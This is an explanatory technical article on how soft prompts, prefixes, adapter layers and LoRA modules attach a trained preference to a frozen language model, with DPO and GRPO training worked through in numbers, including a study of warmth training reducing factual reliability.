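# Soft Prompts and Adapters: Training a Preference onto a Frozen Language Model

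## What does it mean to attach a preference to a frozen model?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods change how a large language model behaves by training a small added part and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Engineers developed these methods to fit one model to many jobs, such as sorting customer complaints or summarising news articles. People now also use them to give a model a preference, which might be a house style, a safety standard or one person's taste. A company can then keep one copy of an expensive model and load a different small file for each customer.

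### Inside the model

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, once for each new token.

A language model does arithmetic on lists of numbers, called vectors. In the usual design, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes it, the model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites every vector. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, each vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. The largest version has 126 layers.

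Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In "she sent the draft back because it was too long", attention can bring information from "draft" into the vector for "it". In the second step, a small network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

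The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps. Training sets them by running the model on text, measuring how much probability it gave to the actual next token, and moving each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Afterwards the weights stay fixed while people use the model, unless someone trains it again.

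A frozen base model is a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed while the added part trains. The text still runs through all the base model's layers, and the error signal travels back through them to reach the added part, so the whole model has to be in memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained a small addition to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. This reduced the memory they needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of GPT-3 itself.

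Freezing the weights guarantees only that the original model is unchanged once the added part is removed. While the added part is loaded, every answer depends on both, and freezing does not limit the addition's influence to the topic or trait its maker intended.

### What counts as a preference

A reader who wants short answers without flattery asks a chatbot whether the opening of her report is clear. She gets two answers. One begins by congratulating her on a strong draft and gets to the problem in its third paragraph. The other is a single remark that her second sentence has no verb. She picks the second. Her question, the two answers and her choice are recorded together as a preference pair, and a collection of such pairs makes a training set.

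The alternative is to give each answer a numerical score. The score can come from a person, a program that counts words, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on earlier choices to predict how much people would like an answer. People supply choices more often than scores. Xiao and Zhu explain that it is hard to write a marking standard that all annotators will accept and can easily follow, and that ranking a few answers is simpler. They rank four replies to a question about living in a more environmentally friendly way, which yields six pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparing answers is often easier than writing an expert one. For example, the reader can spot padding in a reply about tax law that she could not have written herself.

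A pair does not record why one answer was chosen. The answer she picked was shorter and free of praise, but it was also more critical, less polite and perhaps more accurate, and training on that pair can push the model towards all of these traits. Over many pairs, the accidental differences should roughly cancel out, but a trait that nearly always accompanies brevity will not. Someone who builds pairs on purpose can make the two answers differ in only one respect, while pairs from ordinary use usually differ in more than one.

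### Three ways to get short answers without flattery

The reader's easiest option is to write an instruction, such as "Answer briefly and don't compliment me." She can read it, edit it and use it even with a model she can reach only through a chat window. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) objected that written prompts are error-prone, take human effort and are limited by the length of the model's input. These objections are weaker now, because models have become much better at following instructions and can take in far more text.

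For a personal preference, persistence matters more. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test from 3,000 pairs of a preference and a question. A user mentions a taste, such as a dislike of jazz. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks a question whose standard answer would go against that taste, such as what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns, most of the models followed the preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. A one-sentence reminder just before the answer helped a great deal, though unevenly. On restaurant questions at ten turns, it raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 50% to 98% and that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 7% to 91%. At 300 turns with the reminder, o1-preview still scored 98%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 5%.

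Those figures come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The test is also probably harder than the running example, because a request for brevity applies to every message, while a dislike of jazz matters only once the model has connected it with New Orleans. A written instruction may well be all that this reader needs, and any trained alternative has to work better than that instruction.

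Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight of the model may change. Training on the reader's pairs produces a new model, with the preference spread through billions of weights. The preference takes up no room in the conversation, and nobody has to remember to include it. But the new model is as large as the original. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would fill about 35 terabytes. Training also needs a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, or about 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. A laboratory that adjusts one model for all its users can meet these requirements, but meeting them makes little sense for one person's dislike of compliments.

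The remaining option is to train a module, meaning any small trainable part added to a frozen base model, and to load it when the reader wants it. Modules come in several kinds:

- A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors placed before the embedded input, where a written instruction would stand, but corresponding to no actual words.
- A prefix consists of trained key and value vectors that every attention layer can attend to, not only the input layer.
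- An adapter layer is a small two-matrix network inserted between the layers of the frozen model.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The inner width of the two matrices is the rank, and it sets how many numbers there are to train.

Soft prompts and adapters are attractive because they are small. Lester and colleagues could adapt an 11-billion-parameter model to a task with a soft prompt of 20,480 numbers, which is five vectors of 4,096 entries each. The LoRA module for GPT-3 took 35 megabytes, so a hundred modules and the one shared model need about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes. Li and Liang (2021) had already pointed out in *Prefix-Tuning* that an operator could train one prefix per user on that user's data alone, and add or delete users by adding or deleting prefixes.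 A server could also handle several users' requests in one batch, each with its own prefix.

A module should be small and easy to remove, and one base model can work with many of them. In 2021, using modules for preferences was only a proposal. The experiments in *Prefix-Tuning* involved turning data tables into sentences and summarising news. They do not show that a preference will fit in such a small file, or that it will affect only the behaviour it is meant to change while the file is loaded, so both claims need testing.

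A module has drawbacks that a written instruction does not. Xiao and Zhu note that people generally cannot interpret a soft prompt directly and that changing one often takes more training. In practice, the same is true of the other kinds of module, so the reader cannot open the file and delete the part about compliments. She also needs a model whose weights she can load, or a provider willing to do the training for her.

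### Where the methods came from

All four kinds of module were first developed to adapt models to tasks. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) added adapter layers to BERT, a Google model for analysing text, so that a cloud service could take on new customers' tasks without disturbing the old ones. They tested the method on 26 text classification tasks. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, the adapters scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% added parameters per task. Prefix-tuning, prompt tuning (the training of soft prompts) and LoRA followed in 2021, and were also tested on tasks such as summarisation, question answering and turning plain questions into database queries. Hu and colleagues noted that LoRA is "agnostic to training objective", meaning that its two thin matrices can learn from any error measure one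 would use on the full weights. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced a convenient measure for preferences, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs with a simple classification loss. Until then, researchers had usually fitted a separate reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. DPO doesn't require changing all the weights, so researchers also used it to train modules. In April 2026, Li and colleagues called LoRA the de facto standard for parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

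### Two kinds of leak

A module can leak in two unrelated senses. It can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, or it can reveal its training data.

Spillover is a change in behaviour outside the preference that someone set out to train. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found a clear case in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content, and trained five models on the result, using LoRA for the four whose weights are public. The training was meant to change only the tone, but the chance of a wrong answer on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly moved, apart from one drop in the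 smallest model, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the increase in wrong answers.

In the same experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, which is close to what the reader who dislikes flattery wants. Errors ranged from 3 points more than in the original models to 13 points fewer. That is encouraging, but it covers only two models, and the training used rewritten replies, not preference pairs. The researchers also used a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) to request warmth from the same two models without any training. Reliability fell here too, though less and not as consistently as after training for warmth. Part of the spillover therefore seems to come from warmth itself, however the model acquires it.

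The other kind of leak exposes the training data. Preference pairs contain the questions a person asked, perhaps about her health or her employer, and the answers she liked. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. If it succeeds against the reader's module, it shows that she once asked that question. A stronger attack would recover the text of the record.

Researchers have often presented modules as good for privacy. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy preservation among LoRA's advantages, referring to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while the raw data stay on each device. Li and Liang wanted separate prefixes partly so that one user's data would never mix with another's. Both arrangements limit who handles the raw data, but they don't settle what someone could infer from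 the finished module, and everything a personal module adds to the model comes from one person's records.

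## How do soft prompts, adapter layers and low-rank updates change the model's computation?

Soft prompts, prefixes, adapter layers and LoRA all leave the model's stored weights unchanged, but their trained parameters enter the computation at different points. This explains most of the practical differences between them, such as whether an engineer can merge a module into the model's weights or has to run it as an extra step.

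Suppose the reader who wants short answers without flattery uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. She asks whether the opening of her report is clear, and her question is 12 tokens long. The model looks up each token's embedding and stacks the embeddings into a table with 12 rows and 4,096 columns. The question is usually written as x and the table as E(x).

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is another table, P, with the same 4,096 columns and one row for each soft token. The software stacks it on top of the embedded question:

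[P; E(x)]

With 10 soft tokens, the first layer receives 22 rows instead of 12. All 32 layers then process the 22 rows with the frozen weights, as they would process any text. Training changes only the entries of P.

A written instruction enters at the same place, but each of its rows has to be one of the 128,256 embeddings in the model's vocabulary, while the rows of P can take any values. Li and Liang point out that this makes trained vectors strictly more expressive than written words, although the frozen layers still limit what a soft prompt can do.

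A soft prompt changes the model's answers even before training, because its rows need starting values. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the labels the model was supposed to output. For one reading test, they started from the words "commonsense", "reasoning", "reading" and "comprehension". Random numbers did worst in the smaller models, but the choice made no difference at 11 billion parameters. Vectors that started as label embeddings usually still lay closest to those same labels after training. For the reader's module, one could copy in the embeddings of "Answer briefly and don't compliment me". Training would then start from exactly the behaviour the written instruction produces, and would only have to improve on it.

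P is an input, so it cannot be merged into the weights and has to accompany every request. It also takes up context, though 10 positions hardly matter in a model that accepts 131,072. P adds little delay. In a model like Llama, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the reader's question cannot affect the soft tokens in front of it. A server can therefore compute the soft tokens' keys and values once and reuse them for every request.

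### Prefixes

Once a server has stored those keys and values, the soft prompt consists of one key and one value for each of its 10 positions in each of the 32 layers. A prefix has the same form, but training sets its keys and values directly, whereas the frozen layers compute all of a soft prompt's keys and values from P.

Llama 3.1 8B divides attention among 32 heads, which run side by side and use queries of 128 entries each. With a prefix, a head's output for a query q is:

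softmax(q[P_K; K]ᵀ / √128) [P_V; V]

K and V hold the keys and values of the actual tokens, and P_K and P_V hold the trained keys and values, which differ from layer to layer. Softmax turns matching scores into attention weights. A prefix adds no queries. As Le, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* (2024), each layer therefore outputs as many rows as it receives, while a soft prompt makes the whole sequence longer.

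They also expand the formula into a sum over actual tokens and prefix positions, which one can rearrange as:

output = (1 − λ) × usual output + λ × weighted average of the prefix values

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. This share depends on the query, so the same prefix can strongly affect one token and barely affect the next. Ideally, the reader's prefix would have a large λ at the start of an answer, where the compliments usually come.

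A prefix can't start out neutral either, even if every entry is zero. A key of zeros gets a score of zero, and softmax gives that score a positive weight. If 90 actual tokens also scored zero, 10 prefix positions would receive a tenth of the attention. Since their values are zero, the output would shrink by a tenth.

Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the starting values and the learning rate (the size of each training step). They instead trained a smaller table and a feed-forward network that turned it into the prefix. After training, they kept only the finished prefix. Le and colleagues argue that this method also helps training find good keys and values from fewer examples, because each key and its value come from the same underlying numbers. A soft prompt has this link automatically, since the same row of P produces both. The benefit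 may not be general, since Li, Su and Collier report in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) that P-Tuning v2, a later method that also trains vectors at every layer, gained from such a network only on some tasks.

A prefix is separate from the weight matrices, so it can't be merged into them either. It takes up memory alongside the conversation's stored keys and values, and the model has to compare each new token with 10 more keys. Hu and colleagues count this as a loss of usable context.

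### Adapter layers

An adapter layer works on the vectors themselves as they pass through the model. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the standard form, in which a vector h becomes:

h + W_up σ(W_down h)

In an adapter layer of width 64, the matrix W_down reduces the 4,096 entries of h to 64 numbers. The layer then applies a non-linear function σ, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W_up expands the result back to 4,096 entries, and the layer adds it to the original h.

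Houlsby and colleagues put two adapter layers into every layer of the model, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. They started the adapter matrices close to zero, so each adapter layer initially passed h on almost unchanged. When the starting values were too far from zero, training could fail. They also replaced a few of the model's own parameters, the scaling numbers it uses to normalise its vectors, with newly trained ones.

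An adapter layer takes up no context, but the nonlinear function σ between its two matrices prevents engineers from merging it into the frozen weights. They could otherwise multiply the two matrices into one and fold the result into the frozen matrix just before the adapter, but no single matrix can reproduce the adapter's output for every h when σ is present. The extra steps therefore have to run one after another each time, and their small size saves little time on a processor built for parallel work. On GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 30% for a single short request and 8% for a batch of 16 longer ones.

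### LoRA

LoRA leaves out the non-linear function and attaches its two matrices to an existing weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix W that computes the queries has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. At rank r = 8, A has 8 rows of 4,096 entries and B has 8 columns of 4,096 entries, so there are 65,536 numbers to train. A reduces an input vector x to 8 numbers, and B turns these into a vector of 4,096 entries. The model scales this vector by α/r and adds it to Wx.

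Each row of A is paired with one column of B, and the rank is the number of pairs. The row measures how far x points in a certain direction, and the module adds the column, scaled by that measurement. For instance, one row might give a large number whenever an answer is about to open with praise, and its column could push the computation towards a plainer opening. Training adjusts all the pairs together, without anyone assigning them roles, and a trait like flattery may be spread over many of them.

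Hu and colleagues filled A with random numbers and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model starts out unchanged. *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes this as the usual starting point. Setting both matrices to zero would also leave the model unchanged, but training could never begin, because the correction to each matrix is proportional to the other one (He, Ye and colleagues, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026). With B at zero and A random, the first training step changes only B, and both can change from the second step on.

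The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing by r keeps that strength roughly the same when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried. Later studies cited by He and colleagues recommend setting it to twice the rank, because with a fixed α the update may use only a few directions even when the rank allows many. Li and colleagues' 2026 overview of LoRA shows a similar pattern in updates to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The updates had a nominal rank of 32, but their "stable rank", a measure of how many directions account for most of the change, was close to one.

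This fits the first results on GPT-3, where Hu and colleagues got 73.4% with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64 on a test of turning questions into database queries. They did not expect such small ranks to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the one used for pretraining. The choice of matrices to adapt mattered more than the rank. Rank 8 on the query matrices alone gave 70.4%, while rank 4 on the query and value matrices, with the same number of trained parameters, gave 73.7%. They did not adapt the feed-forward matrices, but people now often do.

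Merging is simple because BA has the same shape as W. The software adds the two once, stores the sum in place of W and no longer needs A and B. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original and uses no extra context. To switch to another module, an engineer can subtract BA and add the new module's product. In 16-bit arithmetic the subtraction can leave small rounding errors, so reloading the original file is safer.

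However, a merged model has only one preference, so a server that batches requests from users with different preferences has to keep their modules separate and compute BAx alongside Wx. He and colleagues mention this extra arithmetic because many people assume that LoRA never adds computation at run time.

Hu and colleagues also considered what happens as each kind of module grows. LoRA on every matrix approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises. Adapter layers only become a larger network alongside the frozen one, and a longer prefix leaves less room for the user's text.

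### How many numbers each module trains

A count needs a few dimensions besides the 32 layers and the width of 4,096. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists an inner width of 14,336 for the feed-forward network and 8 sets of keys and values shared by the 32 query heads. Each key and each value has 128 entries, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), so a token's keys in one layer have 1,024 entries in total, and so do its values. The layer listing in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows that the feed-forward network has three matrices.

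| Module | Calculation | Trained numbers | Compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 10 tokens | 10 × 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.0005% |
| Prefix, 10 positions | 10 × 2 × 1,024 × 32 | 655,360 | 0.008% |
| LoRA, rank 8, all attention and feed-forward matrices | 655,360 × 32 | 20,971,520 | 0.26% |
| Adapter layers, width 64, two per layer | 528,448 × 2 × 32 | 33,820,672 | 0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 8,030,261,248 | 100% |

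For each matrix, LoRA trains a number of parameters equal to the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. In one layer, that is 65,536 parameters each for the query and output matrices, 40,960 each for the key and value matrices, and 147,456 each for the three feed-forward matrices. The total for the layer is 655,360, which happens to equal the size of the entire prefix. A single adapter layer has two matrices of 64 × 4,096 entries, plus 4,160 offsets that it adds to the results, for a total of 528,448.

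We can check the full model's size in the same way. Each layer has about 218 million weights, so 32 layers have 6.98 billion. The embedding table and the output matrix are separate in this model and have 128,256 × 4,096 entries each, so together they add 1.05 billion.

The order in the table partly reflects the chosen settings. LoRA on the query and value matrices alone, as in most of the original experiments, would need 3.4 million numbers at rank 8. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 soft tokens, which would need 409,600 numbers. The prefix is small partly because Llama's query heads share keys and values. If each query head had its own, the prefix would be four times as large.

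### What "frozen" does and doesn't cover

Freezing protects the stored weights, but a loaded module still changes the model's computation on every topic. If the reader loads her LoRA module and asks for a translation of a recipe, the recipe passes through the same altered matrices as her question about the report, because nothing in W + (α/r)BA depends on the topic. A matrix gives its old result only if BAx is exactly zero, which almost never happens, and the module in the table alters 224 matrices. So practically every probability shifts, though often by too little to change a word. Merging doesn't change this, because W′x equals Wx + (α/r)BAx apart from rounding. The other modules also act on every topic, since an adapter layer processes every vector and every token can attend to a prefix or a soft prompt.

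The software can restore the original model exactly by leaving out the soft prompt or prefix, skipping the adapter layers or dropping BA. With the design of Houlsby and colleagues, it also has to put back the original scaling numbers. Someone who has fully fine-tuned a model has to store and reload the old copy, with its billions of weights.

Easy removal is convenient when the trained preference is a matter of taste, but it is a weakness when the preference is a safety standard, because whoever runs the model can leave the module out. Merging the module into the model's weights gives little protection if the original weights are public.

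### Which designs people use in 2026

LoRA is the dominant parameter-efficient method. Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it three subsections and covers the other methods together in one. Engineers now often use the word "adapter" to mean a LoRA module. Dozens of LoRA variants exist, but He et al. tested 20 of them in more than 3,000 experiments and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most. The learning rate was the setting that mattered most.

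The current version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, supports LoRA but no longer supports stored soft prompts, which it called prompt adapters. The *Feature Support* page for vLLM Ascend, the version that runs on Huawei's chips, lists prompt adapters as "no plan". Users can still send vLLM ready-made vectors in place of text, but this takes some care. In a forum thread titled *Prompt_embeds usage in vllm openai completion api*, a user reported that the answers bore no relation to those from the same model run locally.

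Li and colleagues attribute LoRA's lead largely to merging, which removes the extra computation at run time when a server has only one task. They add that LoRA can directly change the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts, and that it also works in models that don't generate tokens one at a time. LoRA has also become easier to obtain, because Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sells LoRA training through a service called Tinker. The reader could therefore have a module trained without owning the hardware.

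## How is a small module trained on preferences?

A preference pair consists of two answers and a choice between them. The usual methods use a statistical model of how people choose to turn each pair into a loss, a number that training reduces. The mathematics is the same whether training changes every weight or only a module.

### From choices to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer y to a question x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that people usually pick the answer with the higher reward. As Rafailov and colleagues write it, the probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is:

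exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. If the blunt answer about the missing verb has a reward 1 higher than the padded one, the model predicts that the reader would pick the blunt answer 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%.

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so we can't learn from the pairs how good an answer is in absolute terms. The model also can't represent circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

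To fit a reward model, engineers usually replace a language model's last matrix with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the model to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is that number, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other one.

### A penalty for drifting

The next step is to train the language model to earn high rewards. However, the reward model is only an approximation, which engineers fitted to ordinary answers. If the reader nearly always picked the shorter answer, it might give its highest reward to a one-word reply. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

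maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model under training, π, is called the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the same model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers the policy generates, and it is zero when the models agree. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

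Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. But the penalty is calculated only on the questions in the training set. If all the reader's pairs are about her reports, it puts no direct limit on how the model translates a recipe.

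### Direct preference optimisation

This objective has an exact solution, which DPO uses to avoid a separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one, but it is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible answer.

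Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Since Z(x) depends on the question alone, it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes their difference. The loss for one pair is then:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]

The two logarithms are the log-ratios of the answers, and m is the margin. For each pair, training needs only the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference. The penalty no longer appears as a separate term, but it still acts through β and the reference.

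Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a strength proportional to β × σ(−m). The factor σ(−m), called the gradient weight, is close to 1 when the model ranks the preferred answer far below the other and close to 0 when it ranks it far above. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

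### Training only the module

Training a module uses the same loss as training the whole model. The software still passes the error back through the frozen layers, multiplying it by their matrices, but computes updates only for the module.

For a weight matrix W with a LoRA module, call the input x and the error that arrives at the output g. The gradients are:

- for B: (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A: (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

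Full fine-tuning would compute gxᵀ, which is as large as W. For a soft prompt, the error has to travel back through every layer before it can change the trained vectors.

Training a small module mainly saves memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every number it trains. Training all of Llama 3.1 8B therefore means storing 16 billion extra numbers, while training the rank-8 LoRA module from the last section means storing 42 million.

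### A reference policy without a second copy

DPO compares the model being trained with the original model. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so engineers often keep a copy of them in memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers, the copy takes 16 gigabytes.

With LoRA, turning the module off recovers the old model. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues used this in *Efficient RLHF* (2023) to save memory during reinforcement learning, turning LoRA off whenever they needed the reference model. PyTorch's documentation for *disable_adapter* describes the same method for DPO. The software runs both answers through the model twice, once with the module on and once with it off, then computes the loss from the four log-probabilities and updates the module.

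This saves memory but little time, because the base model still has to process each answer twice. In DPO, the pairs don't change during training, so engineers can instead compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them, an option that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation mentions. Storing them also works for full fine-tuning, so the switch gives LoRA less of an advantage in DPO than the 16 gigabytes suggest. The switch is more useful in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers at every step.

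Turning the module off gives the right reference only if DPO started from the bare base model. If the reader's module was first trained on sample answers and then trained further with DPO, turning it off would also remove what it learned from those answers. One solution in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* is to load the model twice, each time with the adapter. Keeping a frozen copy of only the module and swapping the two versions on one base model would use less memory.

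### One DPO step in numbers

At the start of LoRA training, B is zero, so the policy equals the reference. Both log-ratios are therefore zero, and so is the margin. The loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693, for every pair. The table shows how these numbers change for one pair with β = 0.1.

| Stage | Log-ratio of preferred answer | Log-ratio of other answer | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
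|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Preferred answer up, other down | 2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| Both down | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| Much later | 12 | −10 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the blunt answer has become about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference, since e² ≈ 7.4, and the padded answer about 0.37 times as likely. The odds between them have shifted by a factor of 20. But the margin of 0.3 corresponds to only a 57% chance that the reader prefers the blunt answer, so the training updates are still almost as strong as before. To reach 90%, the log-ratios have to be about 22 apart. Small changes to each token can produce that gap, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and 22 spread over 100 tokens is 0.22 per token.

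A larger β makes the gradient weight shrink sooner as the gap between the log-ratios grows. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios in the second row would give a margin of 1.5 and a gradient weight of 0.18.

The second and third rows have the same loss because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the third row, however, the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. According to Hugging Face, training usually widens the difference by making dispreferred answers less likely, not by making preferred ones more likely. The reader's module could therefore learn to avoid the padded answer without learning to write the blunt one, and the freed probability would go to answers that nobody compared. The software logs each log-ratio separately, multiplied by β, so an engineer can check for this.

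In *VA-DPO*, Kim (2026) ran this procedure on the same Llama model with β = 0.1 and a LoRA module. The preference was an emotional tone, which Kim specified as a point on two scales, from negative to positive and from calm to excited. The base model wrote eight answers to each of 8,062 prompts. A separate model rated their tone, and Kim kept only pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to the target. Training took 25 to 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor.

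The average distance from the target was 0.092, compared with 0.138 for a written instruction and 0.122 for an instruction with four examples. The written instruction was a weak baseline, though, because it stated the target as two numbers instead of describing the tone. Changing β from 0.05 to 0.5 made little difference, and the distance stayed between 0.092 and 0.099. The selection of pairs mattered more. A very strict filter left too few pairs and raised the distance to 0.139, no better than the written instruction.

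Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not change. Kim credits the low rank of the update and the penalty for drifting. That is plausible, but the comparisons include neither full fine-tuning nor a run without the penalty, so they can't show how much each contributed. However, an AI judge rated the answers less relevant with the module than with the written instruction (3.11 versus 3.68 out of 5).

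### Soft prompts start from a different place

A soft prompt normally changes the model's answers before any training, so if the reference is the base model without the soft prompt, the log-ratios are not zero at the first step. *EXACT* (2026) uses this fact for measurement, since the DPO formula can assign a reward to a change of prompt even without training.

Suppose the reader's soft prompt starts from her written instruction, which gives the blunt answer a log-ratio of 4 and the padded one −6. Before training, the margin is then 1.0 and the gradient weight is 0.27, about half its starting value with LoRA. The loss includes the instruction's effect in the margin as if training had produced it, and the penalty pulls the model back towards its behaviour without the instruction.

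Random initial vectors can also damage the model's output without changing the DPO loss. If they confuse the model so much that both log-ratios fall to −30, the margin is still zero. The loss is then the same as when both log-ratios start at zero, and no term in it directly penalizes the damage. In reinforcement learning, the damage increases the KL penalty, so the first training steps go partly into undoing it.

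One remedy is to include a frozen copy of the starting soft prompt in the reference. The copy takes up almost no memory and brings the margin back to zero. This would be sensible for the reader, because the penalty would then keep the model close to one that follows her written instruction. If the soft prompt started from random values, the penalty would keep the model close to a damaged one. Hugging Face defines the default reference as the model before DPO training starts, while PyTorch describes it as the model with its adapters off. These are the same model for a new LoRA module but not for a soft prompt. The per-user version of DPO in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) adds a soft prompt to the policy and penalises distance from an earlier fine-tuned model.

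Another remedy is to start training with the module having no effect on the model, as LoRA does. *LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) adds trained vectors to the attention step of the model's upper layers and multiplies their contribution by a trained number, called a gate, that starts at zero. In the tests reported in *On Zero-Initialized Attention* (2025), this was more robust than a random start, though the advantage shrank in a 13-billion-parameter model.

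Similar reasoning appears in work on images and sound. *Zero-Gated Cross-Attention* (2026) warns that an ungated module shifts the base model's next-token probabilities from the start, so early training goes into undoing random disturbances. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) starts every soft token as a space character, which did best on five of eight image datasets. In a model like Llama, even spaces would take some attention, so the match with the base model would be close but not exact. A neutral start does not always give the best final result. In *AdapterTune* (2026), adapter layers that started at zero gave steadier results on one image test, but small random values scored slightly higher on average. For preference training, the main benefit of a neutral start is to give the penalty a sensible zero point.

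### Learning from new answers

DPO uses a fixed collection of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training. Reinforcement learning makes sense when a program or a reward model can score those answers with little compute. For the reader's preference, a program could give 1 point to any answer under 50 words with no compliment, and 0 to the rest.

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, trained soft prompts in this way on mathematics problems. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. One round has four steps:

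1. The frozen model writes four answers, with the soft prompt in front of the question.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer gets 1 and three get 0, the results are 1.73 for the good answer and −0.58 for each of the others.
4. The soft prompt changes so that the tokens of the good answer become more likely and those of the others less likely. A cap limits how much one batch can change the probabilities.

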